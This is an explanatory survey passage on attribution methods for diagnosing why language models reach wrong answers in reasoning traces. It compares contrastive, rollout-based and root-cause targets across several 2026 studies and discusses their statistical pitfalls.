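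Another wrong trace, from MMLU-Pro, concerns the name for the study of reality in the broadest sense. The model switches many times between metaphysics, the correct answer, and ontology, its final answer. If a switch exchanges the probabilities of the two answers, the entropy gain is zero, so an entropy score would not detect it. A KL score would detect the switch but would not show whether it was toward metaphysics or away from it.

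The distinction matters in practice because *Think or Not?* also uses entropy to decide when a model should stop reasoning. On a question with two options, such as the one about Charlotte, the strictest of its three settings for MuSR stops the model once either option has about 99% of the probability. Across six sets of questions, the method cut QwQ-32B's average token use by about half and slightly raised its average accuracy.

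But the rule does not distinguish confident correct answers from confident errors. On MuSR, it cut QwQ-32B's average token use by 36%, so many traces must have passed the confidence threshold early. Accuracy was 47.86%, almost the same as the 47.12% with full reasoning. More than half the answers were wrong, and unless nearly all the wrong answers came from traces that never passed the threshold, the model was often very confident in a wrong answer. An analyst who used entropy gain to find good reasoning would give high scores to the steps that produced that confidence.

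## Asking why the wrong answer beat the correct one

When a model answers 20 and the correct answer is 19, a developer often wants to know why it chose 20 rather than 19. A contrast target addresses that question by attributing the difference between the two answers' scores, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

People explain their own decisions this way. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses the example of a hiring decision. Someone who asks why a company hired one applicant rather than another doesn't need to hear about a degree that both applicants have.

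Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to language models. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation of "barking" tends to credit the word just before it, "from", which calls for a verb ending in -ing. But "crying" and "walking" have that ending too. When the comparison is with "crying", the credit goes to "dog", and when it is with "walking", the credit goes to "stop". One of their scores removes a word *w* from the input and calculates

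[*q*(target) − *q*(target without *w*)] − [*q*(foil) − *q*(foil without *w*)],

where *q* is the model's output for a token and the foil is the alternative that the model did not choose.

Cancellation can also remove information the analyst needs, because a contrast explains why the model chose one answer over another but not how it came to consider them. In the earlier example where a sentence ruled out a misreading of the digits question, 19 and 20 gained equally, so the contrast between them did not change.

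### Tracing a wrong token back to its causes

The log-ratio score defined above compares two final answers. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place the contrast much earlier, at the first token where the model leaves a correct path.

To find that token, they ask four language models to propose it independently, and people check any proposal that at least two models share. They then look for a contrast token among the model's ten most probable alternatives at that position. If none is suitable, they use a larger model from the same family, and as a last resort, they choose one by hand. The contrast token must put the model back on a correct path. Its logit must also be more than 1 below the wrong token's, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable.

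The quantity to explain is the wrong answer's logit minus the correct answer's. The AttnLRP method passes this difference backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the internal states that contributed to it, until every token in the preceding text has a relevance score. Tokens with positive scores favoured the wrong answer, and those with negative scores favoured the correct one.

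In one case, a user asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style with no commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have obeyed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should count strongly against a comma. It gets clearly negative relevance in the larger Qwen3-4B, but no negative relevance in Qwen3-0.6B.

Tan and colleagues collected failures on four benchmarks and kept those with a usable pair of tokens.

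| Benchmark | Model that failed | Failures | With a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long agent tasks) | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |

Two annotators then judged whether the relevance scores, or a more detailed graph of how relevance moved between layers, explained why the model preferred the wrong token. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the scores alone were enough in most cases. The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, as with "commas". Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.40 instead of 1.41, and the relevance of prompt words reveals little about how a network calculates a power.

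Judging by the case counts in Tan and colleagues' check of annotator agreement, the method succeeded in 18 of 21 cases on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH. These figures are rough, because the annotators agreed on only 47–71% of the outcomes before they aligned their definitions. Multiplying these success rates by the shares in the table suggests that the method explained about 18% of all IFEval failures and 12–13% of those on EvalPlus and MATH.

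A test on 60 failures gives more objective support. Masking the highest-ranked tokens, 1.7 on average, was enough to make the model predict something other than the wrong token in every case. But the new prediction could also be wrong, so this test does not show that the same tokens had kept the model from predicting the correct answer.

### Failures that no single token can repair

The method excludes most failures, and not at random. The main reason was that no substitute restored a correct path, which excluded 67.3% of the original failures on IFEval, 68% on GAIA2, 37.7% on MATH and 36.8% on EvalPlus. Tan and colleagues excluded another 43.3% on EvalPlus because they couldn't identify the first wrong token.

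The remaining failures are near misses, in which the model could have succeeded if it had written one token differently. They are unlikely to include cases where the model lacks a necessary fact, follows a bad plan from the start or accumulates several small errors. This sample is therefore poor evidence that models usually fail because they underweight a word in the prompt, since the selection favours errors with a clear local alternative, which are the errors that explanation fits.

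Relaxing the requirement might help. Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast pairs for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This shows that the results don't depend much on the choice of substitute. However, each of these failures already had a valid pair, so the test provides little evidence about the failures that had none.

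The sample also contains little long reasoning. Tan and colleagues turned thinking mode off for every benchmark except GAIA2, because a model that reflects can leave a correct path and return to it, which makes the "first wrong token" hard to define. For failures that build up gradually, they suggest extending the contrast from tokens to whole reasoning steps.

A contrast between final answers does not require a repairable token. If the dataset gives 19 and the model answered 20, an analyst can compare those two answers at any point in the trace, even if no small edit would have saved the solution. However, the score then covers everything that happened along the way, so it does not isolate the first mistake.

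### When the contrast stays fixed and the answer changes

An analyst can set the direction of a contrast by subtracting the correct answer from the wrong one, subtracting the rejected answer from the chosen one, or always using the same order, such as "yes" minus "no". In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide data that show why this choice matters. They study sounds rather than reasoning steps, but they know exactly where the relevant evidence is, which is rarely true of a reasoning trace.

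They built ten-second audio clips from separate recordings and asked five audio-language models yes-or-no questions, such as whether one sound happens before another. For each clip, they silenced half-second windows in different combinations and used Shapley values to estimate how much each window contributed to the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no".

The paper describes the sign of this target inconsistently. In the main text, the sign flips when the model answers "no", so a positive score always supports the model's own answer, but in the appendix the target is always "yes" minus "no". The appendix's table of signs fits the fixed version, because it lists negative values as the expected result when the correct answer is "no".

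The table below gives those values for the sounds each question asks about, pooled over the five models. Each value is the sounds' share of all attribution toward "yes" minus their share of all attribution toward "no". The last two columns convert the published value to the other two directions.

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Toward "yes" | Toward the model's answer | Toward the correct answer |
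|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sound present? | yes | yes | +.420 | +.420 | +.420 |
| Is the sound present? | yes | no | +.098 | −.098 | +.098 |
| Ordering | yes | yes | +.166 | +.166 | +.166 |
| Ordering | yes | no | −.026 | +.026 | −.026 |
| Ordering | no | no | −.051 | +.051 | +.051 |
| Ordering | no | yes | +.112 | +.112 | −.112 |

All four ordering rows are positive in the column for the model's answer. An analyst who saw only that column would conclude that the relevant sounds supported the answer every time, and would see no difference in kind between right and wrong responses. The fixed column shows that when the correct answer was "yes", the sounds favoured "yes" in the correct responses but slightly favoured "no" in the wrong ones, so the models seem to have interpreted the same kind of evidence in opposite ways.

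The errors about whether a sound was present look different. The sound still pushed the model toward "yes" when it answered "no", but more weakly, so something else must have outweighed it. Morais and colleagues distinguish this failure to integrate good evidence from a failure to interpret evidence correctly. A developer could use the distinction to decide whether to work on the model's perception of order or on its bias toward answering "no".

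The negative ordering values are small. Morais and colleagues estimated the Shapley values from only about five random orderings of the windows per question, and they limit their claims to averages over thousands of questions. The −.026 in particular may be close to zero.

Re-anchoring a score to the model's answer loses no information about a single response, since anyone who knows the answer can flip the sign back. Information is lost when researchers average over right and wrong responses or publish the scores without the answers. Aswal and Hudelot (2026) handle this more clearly in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*. Their model has to choose between two options by following a chain of facts, and their basic score is the correct option minus the wrong one. They flip the sign for the 69 wrong answers, say so, and report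 those cases separately from the 286 successes. In the failures, support for the chosen option concentrated on the facts the model had cited in its reasoning.

### The earliest step that could have saved the answer

Another group of methods looks for the root cause of a failure by repairing steps and checking whether the answer becomes correct. In *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the root cause of a wrong trace is step

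*k* = min { *j* : some replacement for step *j* leads to a correct answer }.

The steps before *j* stay unchanged, and the model regenerates everything after the replacement. If several steps could be repaired, the definition picks the earliest and treats the others as its consequences. In the problem about Julie's book, the solution could be fixed by correcting "12 × 2 = 46" or by replacing the later addition with a sentence that points out the mistake. The definition picks the multiplication because it comes first.

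Testing every step would take a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues compare each wrong trace with a correct one. They sample up to eight solutions from the same model and keep a problem only if the samples include both a right and a wrong answer. A language model then divides both traces into small steps, merges the steps they share, and records which steps depend on which. Starting from the correct answer, the search moves backward to the last step that both traces contain. It tries to repair the steps that follow this shared step only in the wrong trace, and if no repair works, it moves back to an earlier shared step.

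The table shows the share of wrong traces for which a repair at the chosen step led to a correct solution within five rounds. AgentDebug and AgenTracer are earlier methods for finding the step responsible for a failure.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | KodCode (programming) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDebug | 30.9% | 37.6% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| AgenTracer | 27.3% | 46.2% | 11.5% | 5.0% |
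| HPFA without the dependency graph | 54.9% | 81.4% | 34.8% | 11.9% |
| HPFA | 64.6% | 76.9% | 53.4% | 23.0% |

Most of the improvement on mathematics comes from having a correct trace to compare with. The dependency graph helps more on longer traces and slightly hurts on GSM8K, where traces average only about eight steps.

The success rates don't show that the method finds the step in its own definition, which is the earliest step where a repair leads to the correct answer. Every problem in the sample has at least one correct trace from the same model, so replacing step 1 of the wrong trace with step 1 of the correct one could lead to the correct answer. Taken literally, step 1 would therefore fit the definition almost every time. The search avoids this because it works backward and stops at the first successful repair, which may come later in the trace than the earliest step where a repair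 would work.

Chance also affects the results, because a repair counts as successful if even one rollout is correct. A model that solves the problem 20% of the time from some point without any repair will succeed in at least one of five attempts 67% of the time. Rerunning the model from the same point without the repair would measure this effect. The test is the same for every method, so the differences between methods are more informative than the success rates themselves.

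Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on these labels to diagnose a wrong trace without seeing a correct one. With its help, Qwen3-8B corrected 19.3% of 83 failures on MATH500, compared with 11.9% when it diagnosed its own mistakes. Their breakdown of all 500 problems implies that 69 of 103 wrong answers were corrected, a much higher rate, and they don't explain the difference. In that experiment, the procedure also turned 42 correct answers into wrong ones.

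### Saving an answer and producing it

Other definitions of a root cause differ in what they require of the step, and most concern agents, which act over many steps with tools. *ReCast* (2026) selects the earliest decisive error but notes that the remaining steps may also contain errors. *SearchAuditor* (2026) selects the earliest decision whose correction would leave a correct outcome attainable "under competent continuation", which may require more skill than the original model has. *InT* (2026) excludes an error that the model later corrects. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) applies a similar check and also requires an unbroken causal path from the mistake to the failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gives priority to the step that first makes recovery hard or impossible, even if the reasoning went off course earlier.

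These rules can select different steps of the same trace. In the invented trace that ends in 20, a rule that selects the earliest decisive error would pick step 1, where the probability of 19 first drops. A rule that selects the step where recovery becomes hard might pick step 2, which leaves the probability of 19 at only .05. Neither rule would pick step 3, which only determined whether the answer was 20 or 18.

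All these rules identify where someone could have prevented the wrong answer. An own-answer score measures what led the model to the answer it gave. The two involve different replacements for a step. To decide whether changing a step could have prevented the wrong answer, the analyst looks for the *best* replacement, such as a sentence that corrects an earlier mistake. Rollout scores compare the step with what the model would *typically* have written there.

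A step can therefore be a good place for a repair without having contributed to the error. Suppose Julie's solution contained the harmless sentence "Now find the remaining pages" just after the wrong multiplication. Replacing it with "Wait, 12 × 2 is 24" would probably correct the solution. *InT* uses this by allowing replacement steps after the error as well as before it. The best repair point may be all that matters for correcting a model's output or creating training examples, but it would be wrong to report that point as the reason the model answered 31.

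### Comparing a wrong trace with correct ones

Instead of rerunning a model from a repaired step, researchers can check whether the step resembles anything in correct solutions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, sample 20 traces per question and separate the correct ones using the gold answer. In the simpler version of their method, the confidence of a step *t* is

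*c*(*t*) = average over correct traces of [the highest similarity between *t* and any step in that trace].

A variant uses the mean similarity instead of the highest. Another language model or a text embedding measures the similarity. The more elaborate version, GIBS, represents each trace as a graph of intermediate results and trains a network to predict which steps belong to the structure that correct traces share. After training, GIBS can score a new trace without the gold answer. Neither version needs the model's internal probabilities, so both work on commercial models that return only text.

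Liu and colleagues evaluate the scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. GIBS had the highest AUROC in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, with values from 0.58 to 0.81. The highest value was on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and the lowest was on competition mathematics, where the AUROC was below 0.6 for two of the three models.

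GPT-4o supplied the labels for those tests, but people also examined 50 wrong traces from each of two models on MoreHopQA. They considered the lowest-confidence step to be the wrong one in 60% of cases for Phi-4-Reasoning and 80% for a DeepSeek model. Showing a model its low-confidence steps raised its correction rate by up to 13.5% compared with telling it only that the answer was wrong.

This is an unusual gold target because it rewards a step for resembling correct solutions and does not measure the step's effect on the answer. Unlike the information gain of Ton and colleagues, it does not measure whether the step makes the correct answer easier to predict. A valid but unusual step can get a low score. Among the fifth of steps with the lowest confidence, 15–22% were correct.

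A wrong step can also get a high score if correct traces contain the same mistake. The real trace about 66666, for example, contains the misleading multiplication 5 × 4 = 20 but ends in the correct answer. If that trace were in the correct set, the same multiplication in a wrong trace would match it perfectly. The structured solutions in Liu and colleagues' main experiments probably contain few such mistakes, but long reasoning traces often contain them.

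When gold answers are missing, Liu and colleagues use the majority answer to decide which traces count as correct. On MoreHopQA, the AUROC for Phi-4-Reasoning barely changed, from 0.662 to 0.661, and about 80% of the selected traces matched the truly correct ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was only about 28%, and the AUROC fell from 0.647 to 0.573. If most traces share a wrong answer, the method measures agreement with that error and could give low confidence to the steps that lead away from it.

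The same comparison could help explain the wrong answer if the analyst also collected traces that ended in it. Steps that are common in traces ending in 20 and rare in traces ending in 19 would be good candidates for explaining why the model reaches one answer rather than the other. Rollouts could then test whether those steps influence the choice. The comparison would still require the model to reach both answers at least occasionally, which also limits HPFA.

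## What wrong and partly correct traces show under each target

Du and colleagues scored the same mathematics traces toward both the correct answer and the model's own answer, so their results show the effect of changing only the target. They took 30 problems from each of six sets: GSM8K, MATH500, AMC 23 and the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters answered every problem ten times with thinking mode off, giving 1,800 traces per model. The smallest model also ran with thinking mode on, but only on GSM8K and two of the AIME sets, and they excluded the 19% of those traces longer than 600 steps.

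At every step they sampled 50 rollouts, and the same rollouts serve both targets.

### Finding steps that matter with 50 rollouts

Comparing 50 rollouts before a step with 50 after it reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 rollouts both before and after the step. Du and colleagues avoid needing that many by assuming that most steps change nothing, so the probability of the target answer stays flat for a while and then jumps. They can then pool the rollouts from a whole flat stretch, which gives 1,250 rollouts for a stretch of 25 steps.

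Their changepoint test looks for the best way to divide a trace into flat segments. If *K* of the *N* rollouts in a segment reach the target answer, the segment's fit is

*K* ln(*K*/*N*) + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *K*/*N*).

Adding a boundary never makes the total fit worse, so the test accepts one only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty, which is 6 for most of the data. Suppose the target answer appears in 30% of rollouts at ten successive points and in 50% at the next ten. A boundary between the two groups improves the fit by 21, so the test accepts it. With only two points on each side, the improvement is 4.2, so the test rejects the boundary.

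The step at a boundary counts as consequential only if the probability that the jump exceeds 10 points is also at least 95% and the data place the jump at exactly one step. 7,563 of 17,310 boundaries passed under the own-answer target, and 3,600 of 10,369 passed under the gold target.

The changepoint test selects steps consistently. When Du and colleagues split the rollouts into two halves, 97–99% of the steps they selected with one half also qualified with the other, compared with 10–36% for a test that treats every step separately. But the changepoint test misses many small effects, including about half of all 15-point jumps in simulated traces. It can also attribute a gradual change to a single step. When the simulated probability rose steadily over five steps, the test labelled a step in 81% of cases. Gradual changes seem to be uncommon in the real data, but the warning sign for them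 appeared in 13% of thinking-mode traces under the own-answer target.

### Why the own answer gives more consequential steps

The table shows the counts for each model. The totals differ slightly from those above because this comparison used a single set of penalties.

| Model | Gold target | Own-answer target | Difference | Minimum share of own-answer steps on wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
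| Qwen3-1.7B | 800 | 2,425 | 1,625 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,614 | 2,435 | 821 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 900 | 2,021 | 1,121 | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 304 | 617 | 313 | 51% |

The two targets coincide on correct traces, so the whole difference between them comes from wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, wrong traces contain 1,625 more consequential steps under the own-answer target than under the gold target. That difference equals 67% of all the model's consequential steps under the own-answer target. Wrong traces actually contain more than 67% of those steps, because the difference subtracts the steps in wrong traces that were consequential for the correct answer.

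The 10-point threshold explains much of the difference. No step can lower the correct answer's probability by 10 points when it is already below 10%, but a wrong answer that starts low has plenty of room to rise. In the Qwen3-1.7B data, 1.7–2.0% of steps on correct traces were consequential, compared with 0.3–1.2% of steps on wrong traces under the gold target. The own-answer counts show that many of the same steps changed what the model said, so the gold figures alone could wrongly suggest that reasoning matters less when the model fails.

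The ratio of the own-answer count to the gold count also varies, from 1.5 for the 4B model to 3.0 for the smallest model, so an analyst cannot estimate the own-answer count by doubling the gold count. The 4B model has far more gold steps than either of its neighbours. Trace length does not explain this, because all three models write about the same number of steps.

### Six patterns over a whole trace

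Du and colleagues also classify complete traces. They call a point "high" when at least 32 of 50 rollouts reach the target answer, which makes them confident that more than half of the model's continuations would reach it.

| Pattern | Probability of the target answer |
|---|---|
| High throughout | High at every step |
| Sudden climb | Starts lower and ends high, with one step making at least half of the climb |
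| Gradual climb | Starts lower and ends high, without such a step |
| Dip and recover | Starts and ends high, but not high somewhere between |
| Reached high but ends low | High at some step, but not at the end |
| Never high | Not high at any step |

A wrong trace normally falls into different rows under the two targets. Under the own-answer target it usually ends high, because the target is the answer the model gives. The correct answer is usually unlikely by the end of the trace, so under the gold target it is either "never high" or "reached high but ends low".

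For models without thinking mode, the own-answer target climbed suddenly in 48–56% of wrong traces and gradually in 39–46%. With thinking mode on, it climbed suddenly in 24% and gradually in 59%. A developer looking for the one step that caused an error is therefore more likely to find it in a trace without thinking mode.

Under the gold target, the results reflect the model's success instead. The share of all traces that were high throughout rose from 24% to 61% when the smallest model used thinking mode, and from 25% to 39% between the smallest and the largest model. Most of the increase was matched by a fall in the share that were "never high". Leaving out very long traces probably makes thinking mode look better than it is, since long traces are more likely to have failed. But even if none of the omitted traces had been high throughout, thinking mode's share would still have been about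 50%.

Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode and larger model size help because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. The rollouts don't establish this, because a high value at the start may depend on a long calculation the model has yet to do. Forcing the model to answer at that point would show whether it already had the solution.

### Traces that had the correct answer and lost it

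Under the gold target, a partly correct trace shows up as "reached high but ends low". The model got to a point from which it would probably have answered correctly, then moved away from it. The own-answer target cannot identify these traces, because a sudden climb toward a final answer of 20 looks the same whether 20 replaced the correct answer, 19, or another wrong answer, 18.

The classification depends on the threshold, though. In the invented trace from the digits problem, 19 starts at .50 and 20 at .30. Since .50 is not high, the trace counts as "never high", even though the correct answer was the most probable one until step 1. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) instead counts the correct answer as leading whenever it is the most probable one or tied for first. It separates wrong traces in which the correct answer led from the start and then lost the lead from those in which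 it took the lead later and then lost it. The invented trace belongs to the first kind. Another category covers traces in which the correct answer still leads at the end but the model samples a different one. Such a trace may contain no step to blame, because the error came from the random draw of the final answer.

Researchers also use the text to look for partly correct traces. *Know When to Stop* (2026) defines "answer drift" as a wrong trace that stated the correct answer earlier, and finds such statements by searching for phrases like "the answer is". This method needs no rollouts, but a model can state an answer it is about to reject, or be close to a solution without having stated an answer.

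Forced answers fall between the two. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) generated eight traces for each of 367 problems, and 100 of the 2,936 traces (3.4%) had the correct answer early and a wrong one at the end. The count depends on how often the experimenter forces an answer, because frequent checks catch correct answers that appear only briefly. The study also had the model continue again from points where the forced answer was correct. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. The correct answer had therefore never been secure in many of these traces. Forced answers would still count them as partly correct, but a rule that requires a high rollout probability might not.

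To find where a trace lost the correct answer for good, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) calculates the best gold probability still to come:

*V\**(*t*) = max of *V*(*t′*) over all *t′* ≥ *t*,

where *V*(*t*) is the share of rollouts from point *t* that end correctly. If *V* is .60, .20, .70 and .05 at four successive points, *V\** is .70, .70, .70 and .05. The early fall to .20 disappears because the model recovered from it, and the last step stands out. This is a precise version of looking for the last fall from which the correct answer never recovered.

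Taking a maximum makes noise worse, however. The study's larger collection uses 8 rollouts for most points. If the true probability of success were 5% at each of 20 points, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one point showed two or more correct rollouts. *V\** would then start at .25 or higher, and a trace that never had much chance of success could look like one that had a fair chance and lost it.

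*Cliff Tokens* (2026) uses 64 rollouts at each position to find single tokens after which the chance of success drops. It then tests these locations by intervention, comparing continuations that keep the token with continuations that remove it. On wrong traces, removing the token could restore the model's performance. This is good evidence that the model could still have reached the correct answer just before that token.

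Once the analyst has found the step where the correct answer became less likely, the own-answer target is useful again because it shows whether the final wrong answer became more likely at the same step. If it did, the wrong answer replaced the correct one. If the two changes happened at different steps, the trace contains two separate events. For example, a miscount might rule out 19 and a later claim might decide between 18 and 20, in which case correcting the later claim would not bring 19 back.

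### Stating an answer can be the decisive step

Du and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to sort the steps in the traces by function and measured how often each type was consequential under the own-answer target. In correct traces without thinking mode, steps that express doubt and steps that check earlier work were most often consequential. In correct traces with thinking mode, the leading types were calculations and expressions of doubt. In wrong traces, statements of a final answer were most often consequential, with or without thinking mode.

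Suppose that just before the end of a wrong trace, 20 has a probability of .40, several other wrong answers share .55, and the correct answer, 19, has .05. The model then writes that the answer is 20. The own-answer score is +.60 and the gold score is −.05, so the step is consequential under the own-answer target but not under the gold target. In a correct trace, the answer is usually almost certain by this stage, so stating it changes little. Du and colleagues infer that the model without thinking mode often produces a wrong answer at the very end without building toward it.

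This is useful, but it does not explain why the model chose 20. The score is high because nothing earlier in the text had settled the answer. It is also somewhat unclear which steps these are. The changepoint test discards measurements from the final-answer step onward, so the steps in this category presumably state an answer shortly before the formal one.

The pattern varies between problem sets. On AIME 2025, stating the answer was the second most consequential type of step even in correct thinking-mode traces. On GSM8K, the thinking model rarely needed any consequential step to answer correctly, and most of the consequential steps it did write led to wrong answers.

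### Whether a reader can find the important steps

Du and colleagues tested whether a language model could tell how important a step is by reading the trace, because such a model could replace thousands of rollouts. They used four Qwen models as judges, without special training, and the same four as critics, after training them on measured probabilities from five of the problem sets. Judges and critics both saw the question, the correct answer, the full trace and the step to score.

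The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged as the reader flags more steps. Random flagging scores about .02, the share of all steps that are consequential. Because the rollouts are noisy, even a perfect reader would score only about .6.

The best judge reached only .065 on traces from problem sets used in training the critics. The critics did much better, but mainly on wrong traces:

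| Critics, own-answer target, Qwen3-1.7B traces | Wrong traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | .28–.30 | .065–.10 |
| Share of the top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | .55–.60 | .08–.16 |

On wrong traces, the critics' most confident choices were almost as good as the noise allowed. The result on correct traces fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding, also on correct traces, that a model's activations contained more information about important steps than the text did.

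Du and colleagues warn that the advantage on wrong traces may be partly spurious. A critic can score well there by flagging the steps that state a final answer, which are easy to recognise and often consequential. The critic also has access to the trace's final answer, so it could do even better by flagging the first step where that answer appears. A simple text search could do the same, and its score would be a fairer baseline than random flagging. Du and colleagues also consider the other explanation, that obvious mistakes are easier to spot than good ideas. Leaving answer statements out of the test would help to separate the two explanations.

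Under the gold target, the critics scored .028–.092 for all traces together, and only 7–21% of their top choices were consequential. Scores dropped partly because gold steps are rare, so random flagging would score only about .005. But a score of about .60 was still possible despite the noise, so the critics missed far more of what there was to find. Relative to random flagging, they did at least as well on correct traces as on wrong ones. The consequential steps of correct traces are the same under both targets, so the finding that important steps are easier to spot in wrong traces holds only for the own-answer target.

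Other results also changed with the target. Competition problems were easiest for the critics under the own-answer target, and GSM8K was easiest under the gold target. Larger critics were hardly better than smaller ones at finding own-answer steps, but clearly better at finding gold steps.

The judges' results under the gold target need more caution. With the best prompt, Du and colleagues asked judges how much a step changes the probability of the answer *that the trace reached*, and they kept that wording when they graded the judges on correctness. On a wrong trace, a judge that answered this question perfectly would lose marks for flagging many steps that had no consequential effect on the probability of the correct answer. With a second prompt, which was about correctness, the judges did no better than chance under either target.

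### Keeping only correct traces

Many studies analyse only correct traces, where the two targets are the same, so they can't show which target their findings depend on. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) wanted to know when a reasoning model can safely stop. They forced an answer after every step and marked the first correct one, which came on average within the first third of the trace. The models more often restated the problem and recalled definitions before that point, and more often verified results and stated conclusions after it. They interpret this as a change from building an answer to evaluating it, and their method stops the model when the change appears.

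That analysis used only correct traces. The models may have started checking because they had found the correct answer, or because they had settled on an answer, right or wrong. Wrong traces could distinguish these explanations. If checking also increases after a model first reaches the wrong answer it later gives, the increase reflects commitment to an answer, whether or not it is correct.

The marking rule makes that comparison impossible, because it puts the mark at the last step of every wrong trace. It also hides partly correct traces, which had the correct answer at some point and where stopping early would help most.

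The stopping results give some reason for doubt. On MATH500, one medium setting cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's token use by 25% but lowered its accuracy from 87.8% to 82.9%. So in some traces, the signal must have appeared while the model still had a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected.

Belkhiter and colleagues return to wrong traces in an appendix and find differences from correct traces that the main analysis did not show. They count how often a model goes from evaluating back to building and then to evaluating again. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 4.67 of these loops in correct traces and 13.81 in wrong ones. Two other models showed the same tendency. Wrong traces also contained longer runs of a single step type and, overall, a more varied mix of types.

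Keeping only correct traces does not guarantee sound reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on valid solutions to school mathematics problems that a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that 24 of 237 traces reached the correct answer despite a reasoning error, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of those 24. The two results are compatible because a trace can contain an error that its final argument doesn't use, and because the first study deliberately tested problems harder than those its models had trained on. A high attribution score on a correct trace therefore shows that a step helped, but the step may still be false.

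### Pooling correct and wrong traces

Combining all the traces can hide as much as discarding the wrong ones. Only 59 of the 1,000 traces from the 14B model in *TRACES* were wrong, so the pooled average would be 5.2 loops, close to the figure for correct traces alone. In a sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong traces, the average would rise to 9.2 because of the lower accuracy, even though the models' behaviour would be the same.

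*AbductionBench* (2026) studies traces from tasks in which a model has to find the best explanation for some evidence. Averaged over all traces, doubt and backtracking peak near the middle, and around that point both are more common in wrong traces than in correct ones. Without the split by outcome, the peak could be mistaken for healthy self-correction on the way to an answer. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) finds a similar difference at the end of traces. By one of its definitions, the probability of backtracking in the last part of an AIME 2024 trace was .21–.25 for wrong traces and .04–.05 for correct ones.

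These results are consistent with the finding that expressions of doubt are among the most consequential steps in correct traces, because how often such steps occur is a separate measure from how often they change the answer. A wrong trace can contain many doubts that have no effect on the answer, while a correct one contains a few that uncover a mistake. Pooling wrong and correct traces would produce a single score for "doubt" that describes neither group.

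Averages over time have a related problem, because they can make the model appear to settle on a wrong answer earlier than it usually does. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracks the correct option and the chosen wrong option through wrong traces by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images. On average, the correct option is slightly ahead at the start, .285 to .268, and the wrong option leads by the first quarter and stays ahead. But the wrong option had taken a permanent lead by the midpoint in only 33.8% of the individual errors.

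Even separate averages for correct and wrong traces can mislead, because wrong traces more often come from harder problems. For the 8B model in *TRACES*, 59% of the wrong traces came from the hardest of five difficulty levels, compared with 26% of the correct ones. Harder problems also tend to need longer traces, which give the model more chances to loop. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reduces the effect of difficulty by comparing correct and wrong traces of the same question, but this excludes questions the model always or never solves.

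### When the text contains no derivation to credit

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count identical items in a sequence, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They collected stored reasoning from 117 model configurations and, with help from a language model, classified all 697 traces that ended in failure. In 434 of them (62%), the returned number did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a counting method without counting. Others broke off, contradicted the returned answer, or confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began.

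One model, for example, was shown 37 items and wrote only that it had checked the count several times and that the total was 36. If rollouts from before this trace already give 36 as often as rollouts from its end, every step scores zero under the gold, own-answer and distribution targets. If the rollouts instead vary until the number appears, the step that states it gets all the credit, as in many wrong mathematics traces. In either case, no choice of target can show how the model arrived at 36, because the trace does not contain that process.

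Traces with an early guess are more misleading. In 57 traces, the model named a number first and then produced checks that agreed with it. An own-answer score would probably be high for the guess and low for the checks. These scores would correctly measure influence and give a reader reason not to trust the checks, but they wouldn't show where the guess came from.

Some traces returned no answer. In 140 of them, the model repeated its verification until it ran out of tokens, sometimes after reaching the correct count and abandoning it. These traces have no own answer to explain, and a low gold score may reflect the token limit rather than a bad count, because a rollout that ends without an answer counts as a failure. A distribution target has to include "no answer" as an outcome. In another 55 traces, the model computed a number but never output it. The analyst could use that number as the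 own answer, provided they disclose this when reporting the results.

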